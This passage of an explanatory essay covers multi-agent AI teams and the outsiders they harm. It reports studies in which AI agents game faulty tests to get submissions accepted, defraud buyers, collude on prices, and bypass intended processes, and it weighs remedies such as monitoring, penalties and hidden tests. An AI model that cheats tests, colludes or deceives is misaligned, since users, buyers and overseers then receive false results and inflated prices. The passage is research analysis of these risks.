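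These results are a serious problem for team-level objectives that use a measurable stand-in for the real goal. If the goal is to maximize the number of accepted submissions, the team does best when every agent cheats whenever a test is faulty, and a team reasoner with that goal would cheat too. Better credit assignment wouldn't help, because it would show each agent more clearly how much its cheating adds to the score. The person who wanted working software would then also be an outsider harmed by the team's success.

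### Can outsiders be protected without weakening the team?

One response is to include outsiders' welfare in the objective. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents sell expert services to other GPT-5.1 agents that couldn't tell which service they needed. Sellers with a selfish goal, or no stated goal, tried to defraud buyers when they could. Instructing sellers to avoid inequality or to care about total earnings almost eliminated fraud in one-off markets. But sellers with the total-earnings instruction set ruinously low prices, much like the team in the pricing example that charged exactly its costs. Sellers instructed to avoid inequality didn't ruin themselves, but in repeated markets they more often provided a costlier service than the buyer needed.

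A principal who pays for an agent may reject both results. The designer also has to decide which outsiders count and how to measure what happens to them. The team could learn to exploit that measure too.

Another reply is to limit what the group may decide or discuss. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, but agents without one still used public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Written prohibitions are also weak. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written prohibition brought no reliable improvement in markets with two sellers.

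*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides the best evidence for the objection that limits weaken the team. In its simulated organization, agents sometimes caused harm by bypassing the intended process to make changes for each other. When instructions told agents to send such requests only to an administrator, they stopped asking each other directly and the team lost useful cooperation. The restriction barely protected outsiders, because agents still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel and the rate of harm stayed at about 45%. Even without the channel, the rate was 33%.

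Outside oversight has worked better when it changes what agents earn. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a system that monitored public market results and imposed penalties under published rules. Severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6% of runs.

Garra compared several remedies in the two-seller market, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. With a prompt that emphasized profit, prices rose 57% of the way from the competitive level to the one that maximizes joint profit. A warning that someone was monitoring the market cut the rise to 24%, and penalties for overcharging cut it to 8%. Adding a third seller that charged random prices near the competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the new competitive level. Each result comes from only seven runs, and Garra calculated the penalties from a known competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate.

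Overseers can't rely only on reading the agents' reasoning. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept prices above the competitive level.

Weakening the team can be harmful or desirable, depending on what its cooperation was for. In the pricing example, sellers lose 0.229 and buyers gain 0.388 when the rule forces the sellers back to competition, so weakening the team is the rule's purpose. In a programming team, the same agents may be useful because they build on each other's work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

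For cheating, at least, a designer can check the work without restricting cooperation. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would remove only the unearned part of the team's score. The timing of warnings also matters. When an honest agent warned the team about a faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated if the record hadn't labeled the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.
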